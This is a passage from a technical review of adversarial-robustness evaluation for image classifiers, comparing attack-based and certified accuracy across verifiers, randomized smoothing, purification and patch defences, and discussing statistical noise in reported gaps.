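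The same architecture was much harder to verify after adversarial training. About 546 units per image were possibly unstable, and the average verification time rose to 136 seconds. With a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, the network's true error was known only to be between 4.21% and 7.21%, because 300 images had neither a proof of robustness nor an adversarial example.

How much remains open also depends on the software. Tjeng and colleagues verified the certified classifier with three different solvers:

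| Solver | Wrong or broken images | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi (commercial) | 438 | 0 |
| Cbc (open source) | 430 | 52 |
| GLPK (open source) | 350 | 380 |

PGD had reached 411 on this network, so the verifier, though complete, was a weaker attack than PGD when run with GLPK. A complete search is guaranteed to find an adversarial example only if it finishes, so it is worth running ordinary attacks alongside it, as Mao and colleagues do in their benchmark.

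Verifiers can complement each other too. On another of the digit networks, the mixed-integer verifier left 1,645 images undecided, but an older verifier had already certified 372 of them, so the two together leave 1,273. Applied to proofs, the per-example rule counts an image as certified if any sound verifier proves it robust. The gain can be tiny when the verifiers use similar methods. Mao and colleagues compared two branch-and-bound programs, MN-BaB and OVAL, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and their results differed on only 15 of 10,000 images.

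### Undecided shares and fragmented loss surfaces

Mao and colleagues' benchmark uses the same architecture and verifier throughout, so undecided shares are comparable across training methods. Besides IBP, CROWN-IBP and MTL-IBP, it includes three methods that mix interval bounds with attacks. SABR applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example. TAPS uses IBP for the first layers and PGD for the rest, and STAPS combines SABR and TAPS. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

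| Training | Adversarial | Certified | Undecided (points) | Unstable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11 | 0.97% to 1.26% |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.28% | 57.11% | 0.17 | 1.16% to 1.69% |
| TAPS | 62.62% | 61.27% | 1.35 | 1.00% to 1.68% |
| STAPS | 66.09% | 64.21% | 1.88 | 1.32% to 2.64% |
| SABR | 65.56% | 63.61% | 1.95 | 1.37% to 2.82% |
| MTL-IBP | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28 | 1.53% to 3.42% |
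| PGD | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72 | not listed |

The IBP network's attack figure of 56.10% is at most 0.11 points above its true adversarial accuracy, because only 11 images are neither certified nor successfully attacked. The PGD-trained network's certificate is so weak that its true accuracy could be almost anywhere below the attack figure.

The last column measures how fragmented the loss surface is. A unit is unstable if it can switch on or off within the permitted region. Each unstable unit usually divides the region into more linear pieces, and the slope of the loss can change abruptly between pieces. More pieces also give branch and bound more cases to check. Counting the unstable units exactly is NP-complete, so Mao and colleagues sampled 50 random points around each image and counted the units that switched. This count is the lower figure in each range because a sample can miss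 a switch. The upper figure comes from IBP bounds, which can count stable units as unstable.

Networks with more unstable units tend to have larger undecided shares, and the two rankings differ only in the order of TAPS and CROWN-IBP. Six networks are too few to prove that instability causes the gap, but Tjeng and colleagues' timings fit that explanation. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that IBP training left about a third as much fragmentation as EDAC, a more recent form of adversarial training.

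The benchmark covers 30 networks trained for certification, six for each of five combinations of dataset and radius. The undecided share exceeds one point for only four networks, all of which are in the table above.

More recent networks leave a larger share of inputs undecided because researchers have been reducing the weight of the IBP loss to gain clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet at ε = 1/255, Mao and colleagues trained MTL-IBP with an IBP weight of 0.05, which left 0.76 points undecided. De Palma used a weight of 0.002 for the same method and got 29.86% adversarial and 26.37% certified accuracy, a difference of 3.49 points. He also used different attacks and a different time limit, so the weight may not account for all of the increase. His own method, CC-Dist, leaves about 6.2 points undecided on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

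The "about 0%" for adversarially trained networks needs some caution as well. Mao and colleagues stopped after failing to certify the first ten images. De Palma ran his verifier on the first 500 images for similar networks, and certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, which supports their estimate. On TinyImageNet, however, he certified 17.4%, although the benchmark also lists about 0% there. If a verifier can certify 17.4% of images, it will still fail on ten randomly chosen ones about 15% of the time:

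$$(1 - 0.174)^{10} \approx 0.15$$

This shows that ten images are weak evidence, but the benchmark's estimate could still be right, because the two TinyImageNet networks differ, as do the verifiers.

### Do weak attacks suffice on heavily regularised networks?

If certified training leaves the loss surface so smooth, an attack that takes little compute might be enough to evaluate these networks. Mao and colleagues give this some support by arguing that lower fragmentation makes adversarial search easier. The success of single-step attacks in certified training is weaker evidence, because a training attack only has to produce a useful loss. The very small undecided shares in the benchmark don't settle the question either, because they come from PGD combined with the branch-and-bound search.

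Tjeng and colleagues' exact results are a more direct test. They tested four MNIST networks with the same small architecture, each trained for certification at a different radius, and their verifier resolved every test image. The last column counts only images that the network labels correctly without an attack.

| Radius | True error | Error under PGD | Vulnerable images found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
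| 0.1 | 4.38% | 4.11% | 222 of 249 (89%) |
| 0.2 | 10.68% | 9.54% | 531 of 645 (82%) |
| 0.3 | 25.79% | 22.70% | 1,130 of 1,439 (79%) |
| 0.4 | 48.98% | 39.22% | 1,309 of 2,285 (57%) |

At ε = 0.4, PGD overstated robust accuracy by 9.76 points on a network trained for certification, even though fewer than 4% of the network's units were possibly unstable. A low count of unstable units evidently does not guarantee that PGD will find the adversarial examples that exist.

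PGD also misses adversarial examples at small radii and on natural images. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for certification at ε = 2/255, PGD found adversarial examples for 909 images. The verifier found them for 1,070 and left another 36 undecided, so PGD found between 82% and 85% of the vulnerable images.

Tjeng and colleagues also looked at which images PGD misses. They ran PGD once per image from a random start, and its success rate fell sharply as the distance to the nearest adversarial example approached ε. A run succeeds only if it starts at a point from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example, and there are fewer such points when the nearest adversarial example lies close to the edge of the permitted region. At the same distance, PGD also did worse on networks trained for larger radii.

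This suggests that training could push adversarial examples outwards, but not quite out of the region, making a network look more robust under PGD than it is. Tjeng and colleagues note that someone could do this on purpose by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the radius.

The results of Croce and colleagues suggest the same conclusion, though they concern the ℓ2 norm and radii well beyond those used in training. On an MNIST network trained for provable ℓ∞ robustness, PGD with 10,000 restarts left 27.0% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, while their search through linear pieces left 4.8%. Part of this gap may come from training for one norm and attacking in another. On a network trained for provable ℓ2 robustness, the corresponding figures were 36.6% and 29.8%.

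Strong regularisation alone is not a reason to trust a weak attack. The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy is a better guide, because it limits how much further a stronger attack could lower each network's accuracy. If five PGD steps bring accuracy to within 0.1 points of the certified figure, a longer attack can lower it by at most another 0.1 points. A gap of three points could come from a weak attack or a loose verifier, and finding out which requires running a stronger version of one of them.

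### When the attack figure falls below the certified one

As the order of the four accuracies implies, adversarial accuracy must never be lower than certified accuracy for the same network, images and permitted region. Comparing the two totals is an easy check, but it can miss errors. Count as undecided the images that survive the attack without a proof, and as contradictory those that have a proof and that the attack breaks anyway. Then, in numbers of images,

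$$\text{adversarial} - \text{certified} = \text{undecided} - \text{contradictory}$$

The total is negative only if contradictory images outnumber undecided ones. With 11 undecided images, 20 false certificates would give −9 and expose the error. But the MTL-IBP network has 328 undecided images, so the same 20 would give 308, which looks normal. Authors should compare the results image by image, including those the attack has already broken.

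A negative total has several possible causes, the least serious being that the two accuracies were measured on different sets of test images. This happened with the TinyImageNet student network described earlier, for which De Palma certified only the first 500 images. In random samples of 500, chance would typically shift a certified accuracy near 28% by about two points. A subset can also make certified accuracy too low, which a check for negative totals won't catch. For the student trained on the reduced ImageNet, he certified 5.6% of the first 500 images, whereas networks trained in the same way average 14.12% on the full set. Subtracting 5.6% from the AutoAttack figure would make the undecided share look far larger than it is.

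Rounding errors can produce a few contradictions as well. A verifier that calculates a lead of 0.0000001 has proved nothing if its arithmetic could be off by more than that, so a careful implementation rounds every bound in the unfavourable direction. Rounding in the attack can also push an altered pixel slightly past ε. These errors affect only images very close to the borderline, so dozens of contradictions suggest a bug.

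The bug may be in the verifier, in the attack, or in how the two are set up. Tjeng and colleagues restrict the permitted region to valid images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An attack that ignores this limit can appear to break an image that the verifier has correctly certified. The two programs may also be testing slightly different networks. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using averages computed from data. Mao and colleagues found training code that used one set of averages for the attack and another for the loss on clean images. If the attack and the verifier used different averages at test time, comparing their results would be meaningless.

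The best place to start looking for the error is an image that was certified as robust but successfully attacked. The author can check whether the altered image is within the certified distance of the original, has valid pixel values, and is misclassified by the exact network that the verifier was given. If all three are true, the certificate is false, and the verifier's other certificates are in doubt too.

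## How is the attack figure measured for smoothed classifiers and patch defences?

A successful attack on an input certified as robust reveals a bug only when the certificate holds with certainty and the classifier always gives the same answer for the same input. Randomized smoothing, the usual way to certify networks too large for the verifiers described so far, meets neither condition. Defences against adversarial patches raise a different difficulty, because the attacker must choose where to place the patch as well as what it contains.

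### Certificates from a vote over noisy copies

Smoothing turns any network $f$, the base network, into a new classifier $g$. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, has the base network label each copy, and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\delta) = c\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Let $p_A$ be the share of noisy copies that receive the most common label and $p_B$ the share of the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 length below

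$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ about −1.28. With those two shares and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that moving the picture by a distance $d$ changes $\Phi^{-1}$ of any label's share of the vote by at most $d/\sigma$. To overturn the vote, an attacker has to close the gap between the leader's $\Phi^{-1}$ value and the runner-up's. Moving the picture by $R$ lowers the first and raises the second by at most half the gap each, so the attacker has to move it by at least $R$.

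Nobody can compute the two shares exactly for a deep network, so researchers estimate them from a sample. The formula in *Position* (2025), a paper on what certificates do for security, uses a lower confidence bound for $p_A$ and an upper one for $p_B$. Salman and colleagues draw 100,000 noisy copies per picture and set the failure rate α to 0.001, so a picture that is not robust has at most a 0.1% chance of getting a certificate. On a test set of 10,000 pictures, that allows up to ten false certificates on average even when the code is correct. An attack that breaks a handful of certified pictures therefore doesn't prove there is a bug.

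The sample size also limits how large a radius anyone can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/100000} \approx 0.99993$, and the radius is at most 3.81σ. With 200 copies, the bound falls to 0.966 and the largest possible radius to 1.83σ. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates that a finite sample lowers certified accuracy, averaged over different radii, by at most about $z_\alpha/\sqrt{n}$. For α = 0.001, $z_\alpha$ is 3.09, so this limit is about 1 percentage point for 100,000 copies and 22 points for 200. A wide gap between attack and certificate may therefore come from a small sample.

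When the vote is too close, the classifier abstains. Salman and colleagues count an abstention as an error in both the certified and the adversarial accuracy, so an attacker can succeed just by making the vote close. They found that adversarial accuracy rises as the classifier draws more copies, because fewer votes end in abstention. An author who saves time by testing attacked pictures with a small vote will therefore report a lower figure, but some of the reduction will come from the small vote rather than the attack.

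### Attacking the vote

An obvious way to attack a smoothed classifier is to run PGD on the base network and then submit the altered picture to the vote. The resulting accuracy is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but it can be loose. Noise with σ = 0.25 moves a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 colour values, by an ℓ2 distance of about 14. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 may well find a point where the base network errs, but almost none of the noisy copies will land near it.

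Salman and colleagues therefore attack the vote itself. A vote changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they replace each copy's label with the probability $F(x'+\delta)_y$ that the base network gives the correct class $y$. The attacker then looks for the altered picture $x'$ that maximises

$$-\log \, \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[F(x'+\delta)_y\big]$$

The expectation is again out of reach, so at each step the attack draws $m$ noise samples and uses

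$$\nabla_{x'}\left(-\log \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} F(x'+\delta_i)_y\right) = -\,\frac{\sum_i \nabla_{x'} F(x'+\delta_i)_y}{\sum_i F(x'+\delta_i)_y}$$

PGD follows this averaged gradient as it would any other.

The order of the logarithm and the average matters a great deal. An earlier attack by Cohen and colleagues, whose smoothing method Salman and colleagues build on, averaged the losses of the noisy copies instead of taking the loss of the average. Suppose there are two classes and three noisy copies, and the attacker is choosing between two altered pictures:

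| | Probability of the correct class | Average of the losses | Loss of the average | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | wrong, 3 to 0 |
| Picture 2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.51 | correct, 2 to 1 |

An attack that averages the losses chooses picture 2, in which one copy is badly misclassified but the majority vote is still correct. Its gradient weights each copy by one over that copy's probability, so the third copy counts 90 times as much as each of the others. An attack that takes the loss of the average weights all copies equally and chooses the picture that makes the vote wrong. Cohen and colleagues had found their attack ineffective, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that smoothed classifiers are hard to attack.

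The attack's strength also depends on the number of noise samples, $m$. With 20 steps and $m = 1$, the new attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network. It grew stronger as $m$ increased to 128, but did not improve noticeably beyond that. With 20 steps and $m = 128$, each picture takes 2,560 gradient computations. Salman and colleagues also tried an estimator that, unlike the one above, is unbiased and needs no gradients of the network. The resulting attack was weak, probably because the estimates vary too much from sample to sample.

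### Attack figures beside smoothing certificates

Salman and colleagues used the attack in training too, and the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose at every radius:

| ℓ2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61% | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| Salman and colleagues | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |

They plot the adversarial accuracies as curves next to the certified ones. The certified curve for their new networks is above the adversarial curve for the networks by Cohen and colleagues, which shows that the new networks are more robust. But the curves do not show the undecided share of any one network. Each point is the highest accuracy at that radius among networks trained with four noise levels, and the network with the highest certified accuracy may not be the one with the highest adversarial accuracy.

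More recent papers often measure certified and attack accuracy in different norms. The smoothing certificate is for ℓ2, while many attack benchmarks use ℓ∞. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, propose HyCAS, a defence that adds noise inside the network as well as to the input. They certify it in ℓ2 and attack it in ℓ∞ with AutoAttack and with a combination of two Auto-PGD losses, each run for 20 steps with five restarts. They report means and standard deviations over five random seeds.

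For a set of chest X-rays, HyCAS has 61.9% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 86.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. These figures bound different quantities, so the difference between them is not meaningful. On a CIFAR-10 picture, changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, well outside an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. An attack in the larger region could therefore reduce accuracy below the certified figure without contradicting it. Dhar and colleagues mention the mismatch of norms as a reason for the widening gap at large radii.

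Their two sets of results may not describe the same classifier either. For HAM10000, a skin-image dataset, the certificate table lists 97.2% certified accuracy at radius 0, which should be no higher than clean accuracy. But the attack table lists clean accuracy as 74.6%, so the networks, labels or test images must differ between the two tables.

On the X-rays at 8/255, the Auto-PGD combination lowered the accuracy of HyCAS from 89.5% to 88.6%, whereas an adversarially trained network fell from 89.1% to 74.7%. Dhar and colleagues say the constantly changing noise thwarts long attacks. But an attack that averages too few gradients would also make little progress against changing noise, so readers need to know how many samples were used in each step before treating the small drop as evidence of robustness.

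*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, whose transfer attack and 30-point margin came up earlier, has the same mismatch. It uses the same number for the attack's ℓ∞ radius and the certificate's ℓ2 radius, and for that reason calls the comparison a consistency check. It attributes the margin to a vote of only 200 copies. By the estimate above, a sample that small could explain much of the margin, but this is uncertain because transfer attacks can be weak.

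An author can report the certified and attack figures in the same norm by converting the certificate. Every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of at most $2\sqrt{3072}/255 \approx 0.435$. Salman and colleagues therefore convert an ℓ2 certificate at 0.435 into an ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255, with 68.2% certified accuracy. An ℓ∞ attack at 2/255 on the same network would then give an upper bound on robust accuracy for the same norm and radius. The conversion is much less useful at 8/255 because it requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. HyCAS with σ = 0.5 has only 23.4% certified accuracy at 1.5 and 12.5% at 2.0.

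### Why the minimum fails when predictions are random

For a network that always returns the same label, one wrong answer settles the matter, and the per-example worst case is the best summary of several attacks. Suppose instead that a classifier draws fresh noise for each answer and labels a certain altered picture correctly 90% of the time. If an author runs it ten times and counts the picture as broken after any failure, the picture survives with probability

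$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

The count gives 35% where the accuracy is 90%, and it would approach zero with more repetitions. The result would be the same for an unaltered picture that the classifier gets right 90% of the time.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that 35% can be the right figure if an attacker may submit the same picture ten times and needs only one mistake. They tested this on smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers by labelling 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and grouping the labels into separate votes. Accuracy fell as the number of tries grew, even with 100 copies per vote. A paper can therefore report such a figure if the stated threat includes repeated tries and the clean accuracy allows for the same number of tries.

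For the usual question, how often the classifier is right on an attacked picture, the minimum has to come after the average. Let $s_{ik}$ again be 1 if picture $i$ is labelled correctly after attack $k$, which now depends on the noise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_k s_{ik}\big] \;\le\; \min_k \, \mathbb{E}\big[s_{ik}\big]$$

The right side is the accuracy under the strongest attack. The left side also counts failures that happen by chance, so it can fall below the true robust accuracy.

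Averaging a few runs before taking the minimum reduces the error but doesn't remove it. For example, if two attacks each leave a 90% chance of a correct label, and an author scores each on five runs per picture and reports the lower score for each picture, the result averages 83.5%, although neither attack is better than the other. Using one set of runs to choose the attack for each picture and a fresh set to score it brings the expected result back to 90%. If the first set leads to the wrong choice, the figure is too high, so it is still an upper bound on average.

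Another option is to fix the random seed, so that the classifier always gives the same answer for the same picture and the ordinary minimum applies. Lucas and colleagues found that smoothed classifiers had about the same accuracy under PGD with or without a fixed seed once the vote used five or more copies. However, the certificate's error rate relies on the noise being independent of the picture, and an attacker who knows the seed can tailor the picture to the noise.

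Knowing the noise can help an attacker a great deal against diffusion purification, a defence that adds noise to a picture, removes it with a generative model and classifies the result once, without a vote. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) measured 47.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know the noise and 16.80% when the attacker knew all of it. When a defence gives a single answer with fixed noise, the evaluation must therefore assume either that the attacker knows the seed or that the attacker does not.

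### AutoAttack's protocol for random classifiers

AutoAttack has a separate procedure for classifiers with random components. Each Auto-PGD step follows the average of 20 gradients computed at the same point. This averaging is called expectation over transformation, and it became the standard for random gradients, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Square Attack keeps a change only if it lowers the average score over 20 passes. The procedure omits FAB, which looks for points at the edge of the wrong class, where a little noise can restore the correct label.

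The classifier then labels every altered picture five times. The protocol is to keep, for each picture, the attack whose altered version was misclassified most often, and to report the mean and standard deviation over five runs. If the same five runs are used both to choose the attack and to score it, the figure will be slightly too low for the reason just given.

In all nine cases in the original 2020 tests, this method gave a lower accuracy than the defence's own paper reported, and in seven it was more than 10 percentage points lower. One randomized ensemble kept 48.81% accuracy under the best single attack and 45.56% under the combination, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

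The published code departed from this protocol. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports that the code accepts an altered picture as adversarial after one wrong answer. *DiffAttack* (2023) explains that a random classifier's answer is like the toss of a biased coin, so one wrong answer is little evidence of how often the classifier will mislabel the picture. The code then stops looking for a better attack and scores the picture again. This makes the accuracy too high, because the classifier may well label the same picture correctly the second time. Counting the first wrong answer as final would make the accuracy too low.

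The correction labels each candidate 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. This lowered the ℓ∞ figure for DiffPure, a purification defence, from 62.11% to 56.25%, close to the 55.96% that PGD with ten averaged gradients gave. For another purification model, the figure fell from 57.81% to 46.88%. DiffPure's paper had claimed 70.64% under AutoAttack. Buntender submitted a correction to the official code in *Fixed evaluation of models with random defenses*, and it was still awaiting acceptance in January 2025. A paper that reports AutoAttack results for a random defence should therefore state which version of the code it used.

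These problems affect smoothed classifiers much less than purification. A vote over 100,000 noisy copies of a picture almost always gives the same answer, except when the vote is so close that the classifier abstains in some runs and answers in others.

### Searching for the place of a patch

A patch attacker can change pixels in any way, but only within one small region of the image. This models a printed sticker better than tiny changes to every pixel do. PGD can optimise the contents of a patch at a given location, but the location can only change in whole pixels, so the attacker has no gradient to follow between locations.

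An attack on a patch defence can in principle try every patch position. A 5 × 5 patch has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions in a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image. Trying all of them with nine target classes and 100 steps per run would take 705,600 gradient steps per image. A 32 × 32 patch has 37,249 possible positions in a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. An attack that tries only one position, such as the centre, can leave accuracy high just because the classifier is vulnerable to a patch elsewhere.

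Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, use the certificate to choose where to place the patch. Their defence, BagCert, gives each class a score of 0 or 1 at each position in the picture and adds up each class's scores. Each score depends only on a small window. If the window is 7 × 7, a 5 × 5 patch can affect at most 11 × 11 = 121 positions. To compute the certificate, they assume the worst case, in which the correct class scores 0 and every rival scores 1 at all 121 positions. The picture is certified if, for every possible patch location, the correct class leads every rival by more than 121 on the remaining positions.

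The attack selects the patch location and rival class for which that remaining lead is smallest. It then keeps both fixed and runs 100 steps of PGD on the contents of the patch. Metzen and Yatsura acknowledge that this may not be the best location for the attack, because a real patch rarely flips all the scores it affects. In their example, scores near the edge of the affected area were much harder to change than those in the middle, because the patch covers only a corner of the windows that produce the edge scores.

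Their strongest CIFAR-10 network has 86% clean and 60% certified accuracy. Its robust accuracy lies between these figures, and they ran the attack to lower the upper bound. Across their networks, adversarial accuracy followed clean accuracy closely but had little relation to certified accuracy, and it peaked at somewhat larger window sizes than certified accuracy did. Choosing a window size by certified accuracy alone may therefore exclude a network that is at least as robust but harder to certify. The attack results cannot confirm this, because larger windows might also weaken the attack.

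Comparing a certificate with a better one is the other way to find out how loose it is. On ImageNet, an older condition certified 18.9% of the images for one BagCert network, and the condition described above certified 22.9%. The older certificate was therefore at least 4 points too low, which no attack could have shown.

### When a certificate replaces the attack

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) measure robustness in *PatchCleanser* by certified accuracy. They argue that it holds against any attacker within the stated limits, including one who knows the defence in full, while a stronger attack could undermine an empirical figure at any time.

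The defence covers parts of the picture with masks, chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. It first labels the picture under each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each masked picture whose label differs from the majority and adds every possible second mask in turn. If the label stays the same under all the second masks, the defence returns it. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

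Suppose the network labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks (a pair may use the same mask twice). The defence then withstands any patch:

- The mask that hides the patch gives the correct label, so the masks can never all agree on a wrong one.
- A wrong minority label fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the correct label.
- If the majority label is wrong, the correct label is in the minority, and it passes the second round because the first mask already hides the patch.

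Checking the pairs of masks on the clean image covers every patch location and all possible patch contents, so there is no need to search for a patch. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, Xiang and colleagues report 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy.

An attack would still be useful on the 21.8% of pictures that the defence labels correctly when clean but cannot certify. As with BagCert, an attacker could start from the failed proof. Some pair of masks on the clean picture leads to a wrong label, so the attacker could first try placing the patch under one of those two masks.

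## When does a difference of a point or two between models mean anything?

Even under equally strong attacks, two networks can differ by a point when neither training method is better. The gap may come from the choice of test images, chance during training, or small differences in test setup. These effects are often as large as a new method's lead over an older one.

### Chance in the choice of test images

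A test set is a sample, and authors want to know how a network would do on other images of the same kind. Suppose the network withstands an attack on a share $p$ of all such images, and the authors test $n$ of them, picked at random. The measured accuracy then varies from one sample to the next with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.5 points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000. About 95% of samples give a figure within two standard errors of the true accuracy, which is within 3 points for 1,000 images and 1 point for 10,000.

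If two networks with about 60% accuracy are tested on separate samples of 10,000 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.7$ points. A one-point lead is about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone produces a gap at least that large roughly one time in six.

The formula covers only the choice of images. A larger test set doesn't reduce the error from adversarial examples that an attack misses.

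### Comparing networks on the same images

Authors usually test their networks on the same images, and the formula for separate samples then overstates the uncertainty in the difference between two accuracies. Some images are hard for almost every network, so an unusually hard test set lowers both accuracies but changes the difference much less. Mao and colleagues found that 2,350 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had no certificate at ε = 2/255 from any of six networks trained for certification. If the networks' failures had been independent, there would have been about 35 such images.

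Only the images on which two networks disagree affect the difference. Let $b$ be the number that only network A gets right under attack, and $c$ the number that only network B gets right. Then

$$\text{lead of A} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose A keeps 620 of 1,000 images and B keeps 600. The same totals can hide very different patterns:

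| Only A survives | Only B survives | Lead of A | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| 160 | 140 | 2 points | 1.7 points |

If the networks were equally robust, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about 3 times in 10,000, and one at least as uneven as 160 to 140 about one time in four. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.

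Mao and colleagues give enough detail to calculate the standard error of the difference between two IBP-trained networks on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The five-layer network left 771 images without a certificate and the seven-layer network left 620, with 526 images in both groups. So 245 images had a certificate only from the seven-layer network, and 94 only from the five-layer one. The seven-layer network leads by 1.51 points, with a standard error of 0.18. Treating the two results as separate samples would have doubled the standard error to 0.36.

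The same method works for comparing two attacks on one network, if the question is which would break more new images. But showing that an attack overstated accuracy on the tested images requires only one valid adversarial example that the attack missed.

Most papers publish only totals, so readers can't do the paired calculation. Authors could solve this by printing $b$ and $c$ next to the two accuracies.

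### Training the same network again

Training involves chance too. A random seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training images, among other things, and a different seed produces a different network. Mao and colleagues used one fixed seed for their main table, then reported averages over three seeds in an appendix. These are the certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

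| Method | Main table | Mean of three runs | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 35.41% | 35.23% | 0.18 |
| SABR | 35.34% | 34.97% | 0.62 |
| IBP | 35.28% | 34.99% | 0.28 |
| TAPS | 35.25% | 34.89% | 0.40 |
| STAPS | 35.11% | 35.32% | 0.25 |
| CROWN-IBP | 32.59% | 32.49% | 0.18 |

STAPS moves from fifth place to first. The only clear result is that CROWN-IBP does worse than the rest.

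Three runs are also too few to estimate an average precisely. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by √3. Because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way instead of about 2. For SABR, the interval is 34.97% plus or minus 1.5 points.

The number after a ± sign can mean different things in different papers. Mao and colleagues give the standard deviation across runs, while De Palma gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean. Adding runs narrows the confidence interval but doesn't make individual runs vary less.

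According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers trained with three seeds and published only the best result. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With SABR's standard deviation of 0.62, publishing only the best result adds about half a point on average.

Some published leads are far smaller than this. Melis and colleagues call the gains of AD-CERT on MNIST "modest but consistent". Its certified accuracy is 98.53% at ε = 0.1 and 93.98% at ε = 0.3, against 98.52% and 93.95% for TAPS, the next best method. These are leads of one and three images out of 10,000. In the benchmark, the results for TAPS varied between seeds with standard deviations of 4 and 11 images, respectively.

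The evidence for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is better. Over three seeds, AD-CERT averaged 36.75% accuracy under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 0.07, and CC-Dist averaged 35.67% with a standard deviation of 0.28. Differences between seeds are unlikely to explain that gap, but the settings used for CC-Dist might.

### Different images, radii and preprocessing

A result from part of the test set is less precise than one from all of it. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), which introduced MTL-IBP, plots accuracy against the weight of the IBP loss for the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each point has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points or slightly less. Comparisons within the graph are more reliable than this suggests because every network was tested on the same images, but that doesn't help when comparing these points with full-set results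 from other papers.

The formula also assumes a random subset, and the first images in a file may not be one. For De Palma's student network on the reduced ImageNet, certified accuracy was more than eight points lower on the first 500 images than on the full set. The standard error for a random sample of 500 would be about 1.6 points, so chance almost certainly doesn't explain the gap. One possible explanation is that the file is sorted by class, so the first 500 images cover only a few of the 1,000 classes.

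Small differences in radius matter as well. Some authors round 8/255, which is about 0.03137, to 0.031, a radius 1.2% smaller. Croce and Hein used 0.031 when they tested how the scale of the logits affects PGD on Atzmon's network. The effect of rounding can be estimated from the PGD-trained network of Mao and colleagues, whose accuracy falls from 78.71% without an attack to 35.93% at 8/255. If the decline were linear, accuracy would fall by 5.3 points for each 1/255, and the rounding would raise it by about 0.5 points.

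An adversarial accuracy measured at 0.031 is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy at 8/255 (about 0.0314), because the larger region contains every adversarial example in the smaller one. The proof behind a certified accuracy at 0.031 doesn't cover the extra space, so that accuracy is not a valid lower bound at 8/255.

Preprocessing can change the radius by much more. Many networks receive normalised images, which are produced by subtracting the dataset's mean from each colour value and dividing the result by the dataset's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 2/255 in the original image becomes 8/255 after normalisation. An attack that applied 2/255 directly to the normalised values would search only a quarter of the intended radius.

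Batch normalisation is a subtler difference between the two test programs. Mao and colleagues recompute its averages from the training data before testing, whereas De Palma's final networks use running averages collected during training, mostly from attacked images. The same weights could therefore label borderline images differently. Neither paper measures how often this happens.

### Settings chosen on the test set

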